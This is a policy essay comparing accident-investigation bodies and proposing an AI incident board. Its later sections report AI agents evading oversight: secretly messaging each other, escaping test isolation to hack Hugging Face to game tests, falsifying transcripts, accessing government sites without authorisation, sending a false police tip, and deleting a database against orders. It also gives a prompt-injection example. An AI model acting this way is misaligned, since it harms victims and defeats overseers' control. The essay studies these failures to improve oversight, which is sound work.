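The commission's members agreed on more of the facts than this suggests. Both sides criticised mortgage lenders for taking borrowers' word about their income. The majority report found that in 2005, 68 percent of one type of adjustable-rate mortgage from two big lenders, Countrywide and Washington Mutual, required little or no documentation (PBS). An NTSB report with that much agreement on the facts would count as a success, but the commission had to explain an entire crisis, and its members' parties already had their own explanations for it.

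The report also came too late to inform the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the crisis, which Congress passed in July 2010, six months before the commission finished. Congress also had no file of earlier investigations into mortgage lending like the NTSB investigations it had used when it wrote the train control law.

Dodd-Frank created a permanent body inside the Treasury, the Office of Financial Research (OFR). The office can require financial firms to hand over data, and it studies risks to the whole system, but finance did not get a board to investigate failures. *Reading About the Financial Crisis* (Lo, 2012) compared what finance needed to an aircraft's flight recorder and described this as the reasoning behind the office, though Lo already thought its future uncertain.

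The office has survived, though with its budget and staff cut. After the market turmoil of March 2020, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, put restoring both among the top priorities for financial regulators. The office was still publishing research in July 2025. One paper in the Office of Financial Research's *Working Papers* tested whether six large American financial firms could meet sudden demands for cash from 11 clearing houses, the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades. It found that they could, but that the sums were large. A bank examiner might well act on this work, but nobody at the office has the job of finding out why a particular firm collapsed.

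### The Federal Reserve investigates itself

When a bank fails, its supervisors do much of the investigating. Silicon Valley Bank had put a lot of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. In March 2023 it announced that it had sold some of them at a loss. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day, and the bank failed on 10 March. The Federal Reserve, which had supervised the bank, published a review seven weeks later.

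The review was franker about the Fed's failings than a sceptic would expect. It blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that the Fed's supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was, and had not pushed hard enough when they found problems. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The review also blamed looser rules that the Fed had adopted after a 2018 law, and a change in attitude that made supervisors slower to demand fixes.

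All this may be right, but Michael Barr, the Fed official in charge of supervision, directed the review, and the looser rules were his predecessor's. That summer, Michelle Bowman, another member of the Fed's board, objected that Barr alone had overseen the review, and she called for an independent investigation. Fuller argues in *New Investigatory Power for the NTSB* that the NTSB's reports help to "guard the guardians", because they let the government judge whether the FAA is doing its job. A regulator's report on itself can't do that as well, however honest its staff are.

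Congress's auditors also examined the failure, as did the Fed's inspector general, whose review is required by law when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than a set amount. Banks are therefore closer to having a standing investigator than the calls for a financial NTSB imply. A hedge fund has no insured deposits, so its collapse triggers no such review.

### Secrets, causes and moving targets

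Anyone can look up the NTSB's open recommendations to a railway, but the 31 findings against Silicon Valley Bank were confidential until after it failed. The Fed had a good reason not to publish them in 2022, because doing so might have caused a run on the bank that year.

Hedge funds have a different reason for secrecy. Lo, who disclosed that he worked with a firm that managed several, told Congress that funds have to hide their trading strategies because they can't easily patent them, and that the most inventive funds would close or move abroad if they had to reveal them. He suggested that funds with more than $1 billion at stake report to regulators in confidence, or that their brokers send in the figures under code names. That would suit a body that monitors operating funds. Investigating a failed fund should be easier, since its strategy has just lost a great deal of money and is worth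 less as a secret.

Firms also keep smaller problems to themselves. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025), which argues for incident reporting on AI in finance, notes that firms discuss advisories in internal risk meetings but seldom make them public.

Causes are harder to settle in finance than in aviation. Lo points out that a plane crash usually involves a handful of people, a machine that engineers understand, and a recorder. The head of an investment bank acts through subordinates and relies on a stream of news and memos, some of it false. An NTSB investigator knows where the landing gear lever should have been, but economists don't agree on how the bank should have been run.

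Even so, a board that only established the facts would be useful, as one of Lo's examples shows. In August 2008 a former SEC official wrote, incorrectly, that a 2004 rule change had let the big investment banks borrow much more than before. The New York Times repeated the claim and reported that Bear Stearns had reached a ratio of 33 to 1. At that level of borrowing, a fall of about 3 percent in the value of a firm's assets wipes out its own money, so the rule change seemed to explain much of the crisis. In fact, the change had not loosened the limits on these firms. According to figures from Congress's auditors, Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Lehman Brothers had all borrowed more heavily in 1998 than in 2006. These numbers had been in the firms' annual reports, but an SEC official did not publicly correct the story until April 2009.

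Lo made a similar point to MIT News in 2012, after JPMorgan Chase lost at least $2 billion on a trade. He could think of three or four explanations, and wanted somebody to rule out the wrong ones before anyone wrote new rules. He suggested starting with the traders' bonuses, which would show whether they were speculating (if paid for profits) or hedging (if paid for offsetting the bank's other risks). This test is a little too simple, since traders can do both. A Senate subcommittee investigated and published about 300 pages on the loss in 2013. Committees can investigate financial failures thoroughly, but they only take up the cases that interest them.

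The last difficulty is that markets change as people learn about them. Bankers who read about a new rule can design a product that falls outside it. Lo's example of a good NTSB lesson doesn't have this problem. USAir Flight 405 crashed in New York in March 1992, killing 27 people, after ice formed again on its wings during the 35 minutes between de-icing and take-off. Airlines now spray aircraft just before they leave, and this keeps working because reading the report doesn't change how ice forms.

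Depositors also react, and much faster. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, customers withdrew their money from banks that seemed to share its weaknesses, and two more large banks had failed by the start of May. A public report that described such a weakness while other banks still had it might also prompt withdrawals. Lo takes the opposite view, that published reports would push badly run firms to improve by helping investors avoid them. He is probably right about the effect over several years, but not over a few days. A financial board would need to warn regulators privately before publishing, which the NTSB rarely has to consider.

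### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In *A Plan To Keep Wall Street From Blowing Everything Up Again*, the economist Simon Johnson objected to the head of JPMorgan Chase sitting on the board of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He asked how safe travellers would feel if an airline's chief executive sat on the NTSB. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) included industry executives by design.

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) by executive order in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into government agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The board was part of the Department of Homeland Security and could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its 15 members were officials and people from technology and security companies, all of whom had other jobs.

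The board never reviewed the SolarWinds attack, although the order required it to start there. Its first report, in July 2022, covered Log4j, free software built into a huge number of other programs. A flaw in Log4j let attackers take over computers running those programs, and the board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or more. The second report, in August 2023, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies. One method was to trick a phone company into moving a victim's number to a hacker's phone, so that the hacker received the victim's login codes.

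The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a hearing at which three witnesses described the board's faults. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, thought the first two reports had told people to install updates and use better login checks, which they already knew. She suggested that if the board had investigated a plane crash, it might have found that the pilot flew into the ground and advised pilots not to. She wanted the board to identify the point at which each process had failed. She preferred a British report on WannaCry, an attack that badly disrupted the NHS in 2017. That report appeared within about six months and dealt with the whole class of problem.

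John Miller, who represented 80 large technology companies, said his members were puzzled that the board had chosen to study the hacker group Lapsus$, since others had already made many of the board's recommendations. They wanted it to publish its criteria for choosing cases. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, agreed that the board should study particular incidents and leave groups of hackers to other bodies. One senator counted at least 14 government bodies already doing such reviews, so a board that repeated their work had little reason to exist.

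The department had asked Congress to give the board subpoena power. Miller thought this premature, because a 2022 law would soon require companies to report serious incidents anyway. Herr compared those reports to the tabs on a folder and said the board needed the contents. Wheeler wanted subpoenas too, but only for an independent board with full-time investigators. While company employees sat on the board, a subpoena could look like one firm using the government against a competitor. This concern seems right, and it means Congress could not have fixed the board's lack of power without also changing its membership.

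Herr did not want to exclude industry altogether, because a board whose members had no possible conflicts of interest would know too little about the systems. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for those who had to recuse themselves.

### Microsoft, and then nothing

The board's third report, in spring 2024, addressed much of this. In 2023 hackers linked to China had forged logins using a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016, then read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It identified specific decisions, such as the company's failure to retire the old key.

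The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of the hack. In September 2023 the company had published an explanation saying that the hackers had probably got the key from a file that a computer saved when a program crashed. Microsoft later realised that it had no evidence of the key in any such file, but it didn't correct the explanation until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Two months earlier, Wheeler had told senators that many of the most significant incident reports were corporate publications, vetted by lawyers, and that some had disappeared when it suited the company. After the board's review, Microsoft told its staff to put security ahead of new features and tied part of its executives' pay to security.

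Microsoft cooperated without a subpoena, but it could hardly refuse because it sells a lot of software to the government. A smaller or foreign company might have refused.

By the end of 2024 the board had started reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies and reached some of the systems they use for court-ordered wiretaps. In January 2025, on the new administration's first day or just after, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which ended the review before the board had published anything on it. The decision did not single out the CSRB, which had the same legal standing as any other advisory panel even though it was investigating one of the worst intrusions in American history.

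### What made the difference

| | Legal basis | Power to compel evidence | Who did the work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Act of Congress, for one report | Yes | Ten members and temporary staff | Three explanations, after the main law had passed |
| Office of Financial Research | Act of Congress, permanent | Yes, for data | Permanent researchers | Research on risks, no investigations of failures |
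| Fed review of Silicon Valley Bank | The Fed's own decision | Yes, as supervisor | Fed staff | Frank report in seven weeks, by an interested party |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Presidential order | No | Part-time members with support staff | Three reports, then dismissal |

Legal powers made less difference than one might expect. The commission split three ways despite having subpoena power, and the CSRB produced a clear account of what went wrong at Microsoft without it. The CSRB's narrower question probably helped most, because people with quite different interests can agree on whether a company should have retired a key. The commission's ten politically chosen members were never likely to agree on why the world economy had collapsed.

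Permanent staff can continue a board's investigations when its members leave. Bennear (2014), in *Role of Independent Investigatory Agencies in Crises*, set out to compare standing agencies with one-off commissions, and the CSRB's history suggests that a formally permanent body can still behave like a commission. When the White House dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman in 2025, the board's investigators kept working on the Washington collision, whereas the CSRB had no investigators of its own to continue its work when its members left. A statute would also have helped the CSRB, though the repeated attempts to close the CSB show that a statute gives only partial protection. Members of Congress have since proposed a statutory cyber board.

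Recommendations also need a recipient who is required to respond. Senator Richard Blumenthal complained at the 2024 hearing that even the NTSB's excellent advice often goes unheeded. Herr pointed out that the NTSB can at least direct its advice to the FAA, while the CSRB was addressing thousands of companies and many agencies. He suggested that Congress pick the two or three most important agencies and require them to reply. The Federal Communications Commission did respond to the Lapsus$ report without being required to. It warned mobile phone companies about criminals taking over customers' numbers and cited the board's findings.

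## Who keeps the record of AI failures now?

Nobody investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates air crashes. Researchers and volunteers run public databases of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system caused harm or, on wider definitions, nearly did. Laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report the most serious incidents to governments. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, hold the most detailed records and mostly decide for themselves what to publish.

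### Databases built from the news

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which anyone can read or add to. Each entry groups published reports about one event. Entry 1707 describes an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) that got into restricted parts of an Australian government website in June 2026. The press didn't learn of this until September, so the database had no reports to record before then.

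The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories about AI incidents and hazards. MIT's AI Incident Tracker sorts the AI Incident Database's entries by cause and type of harm. An event that appears in all three could therefore have a single newspaper article as its only source.

Definitions of an AI incident differ too. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The database also hosts several classification schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to every entry.

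The newest collection draws on more than news reports. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, company disclosures and court records, and merged 602 candidates into 487 records. In one of these, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a company's live database in July 2025 after being told repeatedly to change nothing.

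Of the 336 records where a generative AI system took the action itself, 81 (24 percent) involved real harm. This share is very weak evidence of how dangerous agents are, because much of the registry consists of researchers showing that an attack would work, and only five of those 285 records involved real harm. The share rose to 31 percent when Kumar and colleagues left out the largest single source, a security blog, and to 40 percent without the ten largest sources.

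The registry is more useful for checking what safety tests leave out. One published test has 1,054 cases, and in all of them an attacker tries to trick the agent. The registry lists 92 failures that involved no attacker, including the Replit deletion. A developer who relied on that test alone would miss this kind of failure.

All four collections are public, but nobody has to act on them. Their editors can't demand a company's files either.

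### The duty to report

Three laws give governments information that the press may never get. Sidhu and colleagues set out most of the terms.

| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authorities |
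| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control of one; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same as California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

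The European definition requires harm. California's mostly does too, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may have to report this before anybody is hurt. New York's legislators first set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but later adopted California's wording.

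California's law is the only one of the three with much practical effect so far. New York's is due to start in January 2027. Article 73 applies to what the EU calls high-risk systems, and Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that the EU has postponed the obligations for those to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. (A separate article already requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the EU's AI Office about serious incidents.)

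California exempts AI incident reports from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027. Governments don't have to find out what went wrong. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the company that reports an incident also investigates it.

### The exception on the roads

Outside boards already investigate AI failures, mainly in cars. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to allow for pedestrians outside marked crossings. The safety driver was looking at a phone. The board blamed the driver's inattention first, but it also cited Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, failings that a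 company might have been slower to admit.

The NTSB has investigated several crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to pay attention. In 2017 it asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using such systems on roads the systems were not designed for. Five replied, but Tesla still had not formally done so four years later. In June 2026 the board opened another automated driving investigation, into a crash in Texas.

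In 2021 the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance, and it publishes the data. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents, so its authority doesn't cover an AI agent that breaks into a computer.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and the tests used fewer safeguards than its public products. Agents that were supposed to work alone, without internet access, found ways to leave one another messages and get online. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, later counted about 1,200 agents exchanging messages, roughly 700 of which joined the attack.

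OpenAI had missed several warnings. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were again passing messages, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system. They shut it down and fixed some of the weaknesses, and the tests restarted two days later.

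The leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. The warning from United's near miss before the TWA 514 crash also failed to reach the people who needed it.

Hugging Face, the victim, went public first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had broken into the company's systems, though the company did not yet know whose agent it was. By the time OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about its own network on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. The next day the two companies compared the stolen credentials and found they matched.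 OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

Other AI executives pressed for details, and more came out over the next five weeks. Hugging Face published a 23-page account in late July, with contributions from OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI gave a talk at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages of their own.

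### How independent was the investigation?

OpenAI investigated itself, with help from outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. It said in July that its board's safety committee would oversee the review. Some of the advisers worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers, which can keep findings confidential under American law.

The review by METR and Redwood was the most independent part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its terms. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They relied heavily on AI tools that they said were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to do the work.

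OpenAI chose the period the report could cover, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the earlier episodes in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a broad description of its scope and terms. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the removals noted in the report.

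This is almost the reverse of the NTSB's party system, in which a company's engineers join an investigation that the board controls. METR could not have insisted on staying if OpenAI had asked it to leave. It admitted that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. NTSB investigators don't have this concern because they don't need a railway's invitation to investigate a derailment. METR stood by its findings, and praised OpenAI for answering questions and inviting the researchers back twice to fill gaps in the data.

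The limits mattered most for explaining why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI traced part of the cause to training, where it found that attempts to cheat had increased and been rewarded, but METR could not check this. According to both reports, impossible tasks played a large part. OpenAI calculated that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that its models had never solved.

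The reports differ somewhat on what the agents were looking for on Hugging Face. OpenAI emphasizes that the agents were searching for solutions to the test, although it notes that most already had the right answer. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test would be marked. The difference affects the remedy, since hiding the answers better would do little to stop an agent that already has them, but nobody was responsible for deciding between the two accounts.

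### Late notice in Australia

The break-in prompted OpenAI to search its older records, and it found that an agent researching medical spending had got into an Australian government website holding statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament:

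- **19 June:** the agent enters the website and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** OpenAI's security team has documented the case by this date.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff notice the message about 36 hours later.
- **19 September:** the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have now been told.

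The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the company had delayed because it wanted to give a full account. OpenAI apologised and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

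OpenAI's models had also accessed two Australian state government websites without permission. The company decided that a fourth case, at a national health institute, did not meet its threshold for disclosure because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". That may have been reasonable, but OpenAI both set the threshold and decided whether its own conduct met it.

### Anthropic checks its own records

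Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began a similar search after OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests and urged other developers to check their own records.

The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found transcripts of the fourth, which happened in January, while collecting material for METR in August. The company then scanned 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration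 error had left it connected.

On 9 October Anthropic described milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had, for example, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies and also briefed the White House. It judged the impact minimal and did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

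Press reports soon identified the Philadelphia police as one recipient. Claude had sent them a false tip about unsolved murders. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

### Should companies investigate themselves?

The companies have a good case for doing much of the work. They hold the transcripts and understand the models, and few outside bodies could search 481 million records in a few weeks. They can also move quickly. OpenAI published its technical report 36 days after admitting its involvement, whereas the NTSB took 22 months to investigate the Bordulac derailment. Some details have to stay private until someone fixes the weakness. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find a case that had gone unnoticed for months, so companies can learn from one another without a board.

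Critics reply that none of this requires the company to control the inquiry. The Decoder reported that METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The events of 2026 support that call. A request from outsiders led Anthropic to discover a break-in that its own search had missed, and OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks without recognising them.

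Companies can't rely on automatic monitoring alone either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38 percent of incidents. Some of the people who notice a problem will be outside the company, as Hugging Face's staff were.

The critics have a weaker case when they question the companies' honesty. OpenAI published embarrassing facts about warnings it had missed, and Anthropic reported behaviour that outsiders might never have discovered. But readers can't tell what a company has left out, or whether the next company will be as open.

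### What nobody records

No public body appears to have published its own finding on why the Hugging Face break-in happened. The fullest explanation so far comes from the company whose models broke in. Members of Congress have proposed new bodies for AI, but no one currently issues recommendations that a developer must answer, the way the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB's.

The reporting laws may not have covered the incident. Nobody was killed or injured, which rules out most of California's definition of a reportable incident. The clause on deception might apply, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it checked, but a company could dispute whether this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI did file a report, California would not release it.

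The biggest gap concerns near misses. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used system for collecting them in AI, and a worried engineer has no equivalent of ASRS for alerting every developer at once. In May 2026, agents at OpenAI were leaving one another notes. This had not yet hurt anyone outside the company, and other developers had no way to learn of it. Engineers elsewhere can now read about what the notes led to only because the agents later attacked a company that noticed.

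## What would an AI investigation board need?

An AI investigation board would need to secure evidence before anyone deleted it, and most of that evidence sits on developers' computers. After the Bordulac derailment, the broken culvert stayed in the ground until investigators arrived, but an AI agent leaves computer records, which a company can usually keep or delete as it likes. Since June 2026, members of Congress have proposed several bills that deal with parts of this problem, and one would create a board much like the NTSB.

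### Which records to keep

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, describe what investigators would need to see. They divide the causes of an agent's failure into system factors (how the developer built and trained it), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors (where it misread something or chose badly). A single failure can involve all three. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page sends a user's private data to the attacker. Both the page and the developer's failure to filter what the agent reads contributed to the leak. An investigator who saw only the page would recommend blocking it, which would not stop the attacker from putting up another.

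To tell the causes apart, investigators need logs of what the agent did, documents about the system and access to it, and details of its tools. The logs should include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In one OpenAI test, an agent's chain of thought showed that it planned to cheat by skipping some software checks. Public incident databases usually lack this material because companies consider it sensitive. The chain of thought can also be misleading. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide the behaviour, so a board would need the training records to decide how far to trust the logs.

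Some causes don't show up in logs. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users too much. The company suspected several changes to training, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. Millions of logged conversations would show the flattery but not its cause. To find the cause, an investigator would need a dated list of the changes and, ideally, the model versions from before and after them.

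A board would also need records about the company. Sidhu and colleagues want developers to preserve evidence of who approved a change, which safeguards were supposed to be in place, and how warnings should have reached managers. These records would be at least as useful as the agents' transcripts for explaining why OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June.

A year seems a reasonable minimum for companies to keep these records, given the incidents of 2026. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to document its agent's entry into the Australian Medicare website, and Anthropic found one of its break-ins about seven months after it happened. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days might have found nothing in either case.

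Keeping logs that long risks exposing customers whose conversations are in them, because replacing names with codes doesn't always hide who people are. But the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's four incidents all happened during the companies' own tests. A law could require companies to keep test records for a long time and customers' data for a shorter period.

### When the duty begins

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to preserve a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that make up the model) and its telemetry (data on how it ran). Rep. Ted Lieu's office said in announcing the bill that the requirement was meant to make sure "we actually learn from failures".

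The bill would require a company to preserve its logs only once the Department of Homeland Security issued an emergency order. The department would first have to decide that a serious incident had occurred and consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have 15 days to report the incident, and nothing in the bill would stop it from deleting logs on its usual schedule until the order came. Starting the duty as soon as staff suspected an incident would cost little and close most of this gap.

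Storing old models is a fairly small burden. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Companies are probably most likely to delete versions the public never used. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) notes that one of the models in the Hugging Face break-in was a prerelease version. A company has little commercial reason to keep such a model once it has a better one.

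The company should probably hold the preserved weights itself and let investigators work on its premises. Thieves would want the weights, and the CSB's weak information security suggests that a small agency might struggle to protect them.

Much of the technology for keeping such records exists. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI systems while they run, and found that major providers already had the technical basis for 15 of them in commercial use. But that readiness depends on the cooperation of the company running the system, which could edit its own logs to mislead investigators. One remedy would be to lodge a digital fingerprint of each log, a short code that no longer matches if anybody alters the file, with an outside body.

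### Power and independence

A board also needs the power to compel evidence, so that it doesn't depend on an invitation as METR did. It should be able to subpoena developers, their cloud providers and partners, and businesses that build products on their models, because each may hold some of the evidence.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, where the developer can't see what it does and there may be no logs for a board to subpoena. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has acknowledged that the Kill Switch Act, as written, would not affect these models. A board might have to work from the victim's records, as Hugging Face did with its own in July before it knew whose agent had broken in.

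The board should be independent of regulators because the government may have contributed to a failure. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export control order that led to Anthropic's two most powerful models going offline. Lieu, a California Democrat and the Kill Switch Act's main sponsor, complains that officials had to improvise, using a trade power never meant for AI emergencies. If such an order came too late, or shut down something harmless, a board inside the Commerce Department would have to criticise its own department.

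A bill from Sen. Warner's office (2026) would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board of roughly that kind. The commerce secretary would set it up and choose some of its members, and the heads of other agencies would choose others. The Senate committee that designed the CSB rejected a similar arrangement in 1990. Such an arrangement may be harmless in an advisory body, but it would be a poor starting point for an investigative one.

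The board's findings shouldn't assign blame, because engineers who fear prosecution will say as little as they can. That fear may grow, since Senator Josh Hawley has suggested making developers criminally liable when their agents hack someone, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026). Prosecutors should have to gather their own evidence, as they do after an air crash.

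### Near misses that stay secret

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote near misses into the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Developers of the models it covers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about a model that tried to deceive its operators, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access, even if nobody came to harm. They would also have to report serious incidents that only luck had prevented. (If a safeguard just managed to stop the incident, that clause wouldn't apply, although the case might be equally instructive.)

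If this bill had been law in May, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agents' message board by early June, about a month before the break-in. The bill exempts misbehaviour that a test is designed to provoke, but OpenAI was not trying to make its agents pass notes or reach the internet.

Even then, other developers might not have heard about it. The bill would keep reports confidential, apart from briefings for ten congressional leaders and sharing between agencies. Courts couldn't use a report against the company that filed it, and governments couldn't use it to regulate that company, except to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. That exception might be wide. Still, the protection goes further than the one American pilots get, because the FAA can change a procedure for every airline in response to a pilot's report. An AI board should have the same freedom and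 publish a version of each useful report.

Engineers would also need somewhere to report what their company had missed or played down. NASA's practice of removing names and airports from reports works because there are so many of both. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so a reader of an anonymized report could often guess the company and perhaps the team. Legal protection from retaliation would probably help AI engineers more than anonymity.

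### Who has to answer

The board should number its recommendations, publish their status and be able to demand replies. England's rule for health care, which requires every recipient to reply, would suit AI better than the NTSB's, which exempts companies. AI has no equivalent of the FAA to receive most of the recommendations, so more of them would go to companies. There are few frontier developers, so the board could write to all of them and publish their answers side by side.

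A company can reply to a recommendation and then do nothing, so some regulator must be able to turn the most important recommendations into rules. The long failure of voluntary guidance on remote isolation valves suggests that this power is needed. The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November, would make developers publish and enforce safety frameworks, with civil penalties for violations. It might provide the necessary power if someone also had the job of updating the requirements after each investigation.

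Permanent staff and secure money are harder to guarantee. A levy on frontier developers, fixed by statute, would spare the board annual budget fights like the CSB's. Developers would be paying their own investigator, but they couldn't threaten to withhold the money. The law should also let members stay on until their successors arrive, so that a president can't stop the board's work by nominating nobody.

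### What has been proposed

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has come closest to proposing such a board. His bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, according to *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with at most three from one party. The board would employ engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts, and could subpoena witnesses. It would examine hacks by AI agents, near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight, but would not assign fault or liability.

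This is a good design for investigating hacks, but it would leave out many other AI failures. The board would review hacks that affected federal computer systems or critical infrastructure, so a medical chatbot that gave thousands of people the same dangerous advice would presumably fall outside its remit. Its members would also need presidential appointment and Senate confirmation, an arrangement that may leave the CSB without members in 2027.

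DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, reported a second proposal in November that came with safeguards for the government's own AI agents. The proposed board's name is similar to that of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had part-time members and no subpoena power. Both weaknesses would be worth avoiding this time.

Utah lets some AI companies test products with exemptions from its rules. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a plan by Michelle Sipics, a fellow at the Aspen Policy Academy, that relies on those companies pledging to publish the findings of investigations into their failures. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate together. The state could presumably withhold exemptions from a company that refused to sign. But the pledge would cover only companies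 that wanted exemptions, and the largest developers may not want them.

| Proposal | Who would investigate | How they would get evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Five members with technical staff | Subpoenas | Hacks affecting federal systems or critical infrastructure |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security, which could also order shutdowns and impose fines | Subpoenas; preserved weights and telemetry after an order | Leaves out incidents during structured testing |
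| AI Incident Reporting Act | Commerce Department | Compulsory reports within seven days; subpoenas to check compliance | Reports stay confidential |
| Utah pledge | Officials, developers and experts together | Companies' cooperation | Only companies in the state's programme |

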